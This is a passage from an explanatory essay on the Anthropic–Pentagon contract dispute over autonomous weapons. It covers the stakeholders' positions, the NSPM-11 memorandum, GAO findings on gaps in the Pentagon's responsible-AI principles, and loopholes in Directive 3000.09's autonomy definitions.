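The clause was also narrower than it sounds. Amodei said in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove necessary for defence. Campaigners who object to any machine choosing whom to kill want a permanent ban, however reliable the software becomes. The clause did not cover decision support either. US forces could use Claude to rank targets in Iran without breaching it, because a person formally made each decision. Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting would have stopped that use.

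### Who took sides

Opinion on the case didn't split along the two framings. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, supported Anthropic in a court brief in March. According to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, OpenAI "rushed" to agree a deal without Anthropic's constraints, hours before the war with Iran began. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI replaced it, although both companies warn about losing control of AI and their heads told the Security Council seven months later that AI needed stronger safeguards. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with the president's eldest son, dropped a planned investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

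Among disarmament groups, the Arms Control Association came closest to siding with Anthropic. Its report *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Pentagon's measures as "unprecedented coercive actions", which is more a condemnation of the government's methods than an endorsement of Anthropic's clause.

Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and FLI were not parties to either lawsuit, and none had a simple reason to back either side. All three want legal limits on autonomous weapons. A clause in one supplier's contract can't replace those limits, as OpenAI's deal showed within days. FLI shared Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons but publicised the November statement condemning the company. Any silence from the ICRC would mean little, because it needs the trust of armed forces and usually raises its concerns with them in private.

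Anthropic's refusal, which risked a large contract and much more business, is still among the costlier commitments to limiting autonomous weapons that anyone in the catastrophic-risk camp has made. The company may also have expected the refusal to attract customers and staff. The other half of the dispute, surveillance of Americans, is a civil liberties issue that fits neither framing. No humanitarian organisation helped draft the clause or shared the cost, so the refusal wasn't an alliance.

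The NSPM-11 memorandum, which Trump signed in June while the litigation continued, made the Pentagon's position general policy. It bans suppliers from being able to disable a system and tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its principles. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the fight could not have taken this form in Europe. But the EU's AI Act would not have settled the underlying question, because it doesn't apply to AI used exclusively by armed forces.

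### Written rules and what armies do

Official texts are good evidence of what a government wants others to believe and, when an order comes with a deadline or a budget, of what it has ordered. They are much weaker evidence of what happens on a base or in an operations room.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provides a rare check on whether Pentagon AI projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically. Six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether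 anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the principles had existed since 2021.

Staffing is part of the explanation. The Pentagon division that teaches these principles was authorized to employ ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had three, and the GAO thought the department unlikely to hire more. Crowding out requires a scarce resource, and staff were scarce in this office, whose work would help both military lawyers and AI safety researchers. But nothing in the GAO's findings suggests that the division was short of staff because people had moved to work on extinction risk. The department was expanding its AI projects at the time and had told its staff to move quickly.

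Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that Directive 3000.09 sets its rules partly by defining levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review if the military doesn't intend to use it autonomously. Suppose a drone can find and attack a vehicle by itself, but its manual requires the operator to confirm each target. The drone counts as semi-autonomous. If an enemy jams the radio link and the unit changes a setting so that the drone no longer waits for confirmation, the same hardware becomes an autonomous weapon, without a new design for senior officials to review.

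The gap is probably wider in countries that publish less. China's diplomats call for human control of weapons, but the Chinese army doesn't publish its rules for using them. India's five principles don't show which systems have passed an evaluation, or whether any has failed. The United States looks worse than either partly because its auditors, courts and reporters have documented so much of its practice.
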